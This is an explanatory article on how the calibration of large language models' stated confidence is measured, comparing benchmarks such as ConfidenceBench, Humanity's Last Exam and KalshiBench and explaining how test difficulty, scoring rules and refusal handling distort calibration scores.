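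The results for newer models are less clear. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. In the published results, the rank correlation between accuracy and a better Brier score is 0.91, close to the earlier finding. But the correlation between accuracy and a better ECE is 0.81, so calibration error was far from independent of accuracy.

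This may be because *Safetywashing* used the probabilities that models gave to the options, while *ConfidenceBench* used stated confidence on far fewer questions. Overconfidence among the weaker models is probably another reason. If a model's confidence is too high and stays about the same, each additional right answer reduces the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Whether calibration error is independent of capability therefore depends on the models and questions as well as the formula.

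ffrench-Constant and colleagues argue that calibration is distinct from accuracy because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because Gemini and the model in first place, Claude Opus 4.6, both had a Brier score of 0.103. A better argument comes from comparing each score with what a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy would get. For Opus, which was right 76.0% of the time, that is 0.182, and for Gemini, at 82.7%, it is 0.143. Opus improved on its constant by 44% and Gemini by 28%, so Opus's stated confidence added more information. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and improved on the constant by about half.

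Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. This comparison is also misleading, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.21, which is worse than random guessing. On a very hard test, a model can get an excellent Brier score by answering nearly every question wrong and reporting very low confidence.

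### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam*, which Scale Labs made with the Center for AI Safety, is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In response to a prompt, each model gives a final answer and an estimate of its confidence. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the correct one. The exam's leaderboard reports the RMS calibration error, as a percentage, for nearly every model.

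Suppose a model gives a confidence of 90% on every question. All its answers fall into one group, so its calibration error is the difference between 90% and its accuracy. The error is 85 percentage points at 5% accuracy and 40 points at 50% accuracy, although the model's stated confidence is the same in both cases.

The leaderboard follows this pattern. When it first appeared, the models were less than 10% accurate and had errors above 80. After the September 2026 update, the correlation between accuracy and error was −0.83 across the 53 entries that had both numbers. The last column of the table gives the constant confidence that would produce each error. This value is also the highest average confidence the model could have had, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the RMS error.

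| Position | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| 19 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |

The models ranked second and third are almost equally accurate, so the difference between calibration errors of 20 and 51 must come from their confidence. The same is true of the models ranked 19th and 20th. These differences are large enough to matter to users, but a person who saw only the accuracy column would treat the second and third models as interchangeable.

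Comparing the first-place model with the third is harder because their accuracy differs. The first-place model's error is 12 points lower. But if the third model became 54.8% accurate and its confidence stayed at 97%, its error would fall to about 43, so accuracy alone accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. Before crediting a new model with better calibration, an evaluator should work out how much the error would have fallen if confidence had stayed the same.

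The choice of questions also raised the error. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and a question could go on to human review only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 questions went on to review.

This kind of filter makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. If the organisers keep only those 100, the model is 90% confident and 0% accurate on the finished exam, which is a calibration error of 90 percentage points. The effect is strongest for the models used as the filter and should be weaker for later models, but it doesn't disappear if they make some of the same mistakes.

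Wrong answer keys also add to the error. The organisers ran a bug bounty until March 2025 and removed the confirmed errors. They also removed questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. The September 2026 version, HLE-Rolling, replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Accuracy and calibration scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### KalshiBench and the effect of reasoning

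Prediction markets provide questions that were not selected for having caused models to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events in areas such as sport, politics and business. Five models predicted the outcomes of 300 questions. All were settled after 1 October 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results.

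The main result was that Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120 and GPT-5.2, at its longest reasoning setting, had 0.395, although their accuracy differed by only four points. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, perhaps because a model that reasons for longer generates more arguments for its first guess.

The detailed results suggest another explanation. The prompt asked the model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answers no should give a number below 50. The table compares how often each model answered no with how often it gave a number below 50. The last column shows confidence in the favoured outcome, so 10 and 90 both count as 90%.

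| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. Its numbers were almost certainly its confidence in the answer it had given. If it answered no and wrote 95, the scoring treated this as a 95% forecast of yes, so a confident, correct answer counted as a serious error. The other models, except Claude, seem to have done the same on many questions. The ECEs in this study therefore largely measure how often each model used the scale as intended.

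The models are still overconfident in the last column, which mostly avoids this problem. But GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, because Qwen3's gap is slightly larger. Nel also compared different companies' models instead of one model at different levels of reasoning, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues did make that comparison, with GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting, and ECE was between 0.067 and 0.078 at all three. A moderate amount of reasoning may have helped a little, and there is no sign that more of it did harm.

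### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, found the same pattern in 11 models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits how freely they could choose an analysis after seeing the results. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance test, where accuracy was only 58.6%. On the easier school science and reading comprehension questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

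These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers wrote a new one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for every guess. The averages for the narrowest and widest ranges were:

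| Range | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough. The true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46.

The researchers measured this for each model with a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that overconfidence does not change with difficulty, and a coefficient of 1 means that it rises point for point with difficulty, as it would if the model's confidence never changed. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a coefficient of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a coefficient of 0.053. The five reasoning models had an average coefficient of 0.168 and an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.732 and 0.150 for the six chat models. This is further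 evidence against the idea that reasoning harms calibration, although the reasoning models also differed from the chat models in other ways.

A model can appear overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones without any bias towards confidence. This happens if its confidence is only a rough signal of its accuracy, because its confidence then varies less than its accuracy does. A finding of overconfidence may therefore reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the model. Nearly all models will appear overconfident on a test where they score 5%, and the same models may appear underconfident on one where they score 95%.

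This also complicates comparisons between a strong model and a weak one. The same questions are easier for the strong model, which may be why it is less overconfident. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing both models at several levels of difficulty and comparing their overconfidence where their accuracy is similar. LifeEval goes further by using questions that each have a known best possible score, which is the same for all models.

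### Missing answers and chat formats

Studies also treat missing answers differently. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form. All the models were therefore compared on the same questions, but only 86 of the 230 logic problems were left, and those may be easier than average. The paper also dropped 54 replies in which models hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", though these were arguably some of the best expressions of uncertainty in the study.

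*ConfidenceBench* kept unanswered questions and scored them as random guesses with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of questions, and most of the refusals in the study concerned words from copyrighted books. Each refusal adds an expected penalty of 0.1875 before averaging, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence, so refusing on copyright grounds can improve a model's calibration score. Keeping unanswered questions and excluding them are both defensible, but an evaluator can't compare scores from studies that use different rules.

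In *Safetywashing*, RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models with different chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and found that the models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with every template. The gap therefore seems to come from the chat models' further training rather than the chat format.

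### What developers report

Users can compare the calibration of new models only if developers measure it in the same way, and most developers publish no calibration results. The September 2026 review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense covered nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The two researchers describe the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. It also covers only one release from each family. OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4 in 2023, but not for later releases.

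The extra work involved is a poor explanation for the omission. A calibration score needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and developers already make that judgement for most benchmarks. They could get the confidence by asking for it in the prompt or saving the token probabilities. Long, open-ended replies are harder to score because it is less clear what counts as the answer or as its confidence.

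Outside evaluators supply some of the missing figures. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy, but Scale Labs also emphasises calibration error and publishes it for 53 of the 55 entries. Sonnet 5.5, which is in fourth place with 46.1% accuracy, is one of the two entries without a calibration figure.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. The choice of score would matter, because a column of Brier scores would mostly repeat the accuracy column, and a column of ECE or RMS errors could do much the same on a test that is hard for most models. To compare models, readers would also need to know the accuracy, the average confidence, the exact wording of the request for confidence, and how refusals were treated.
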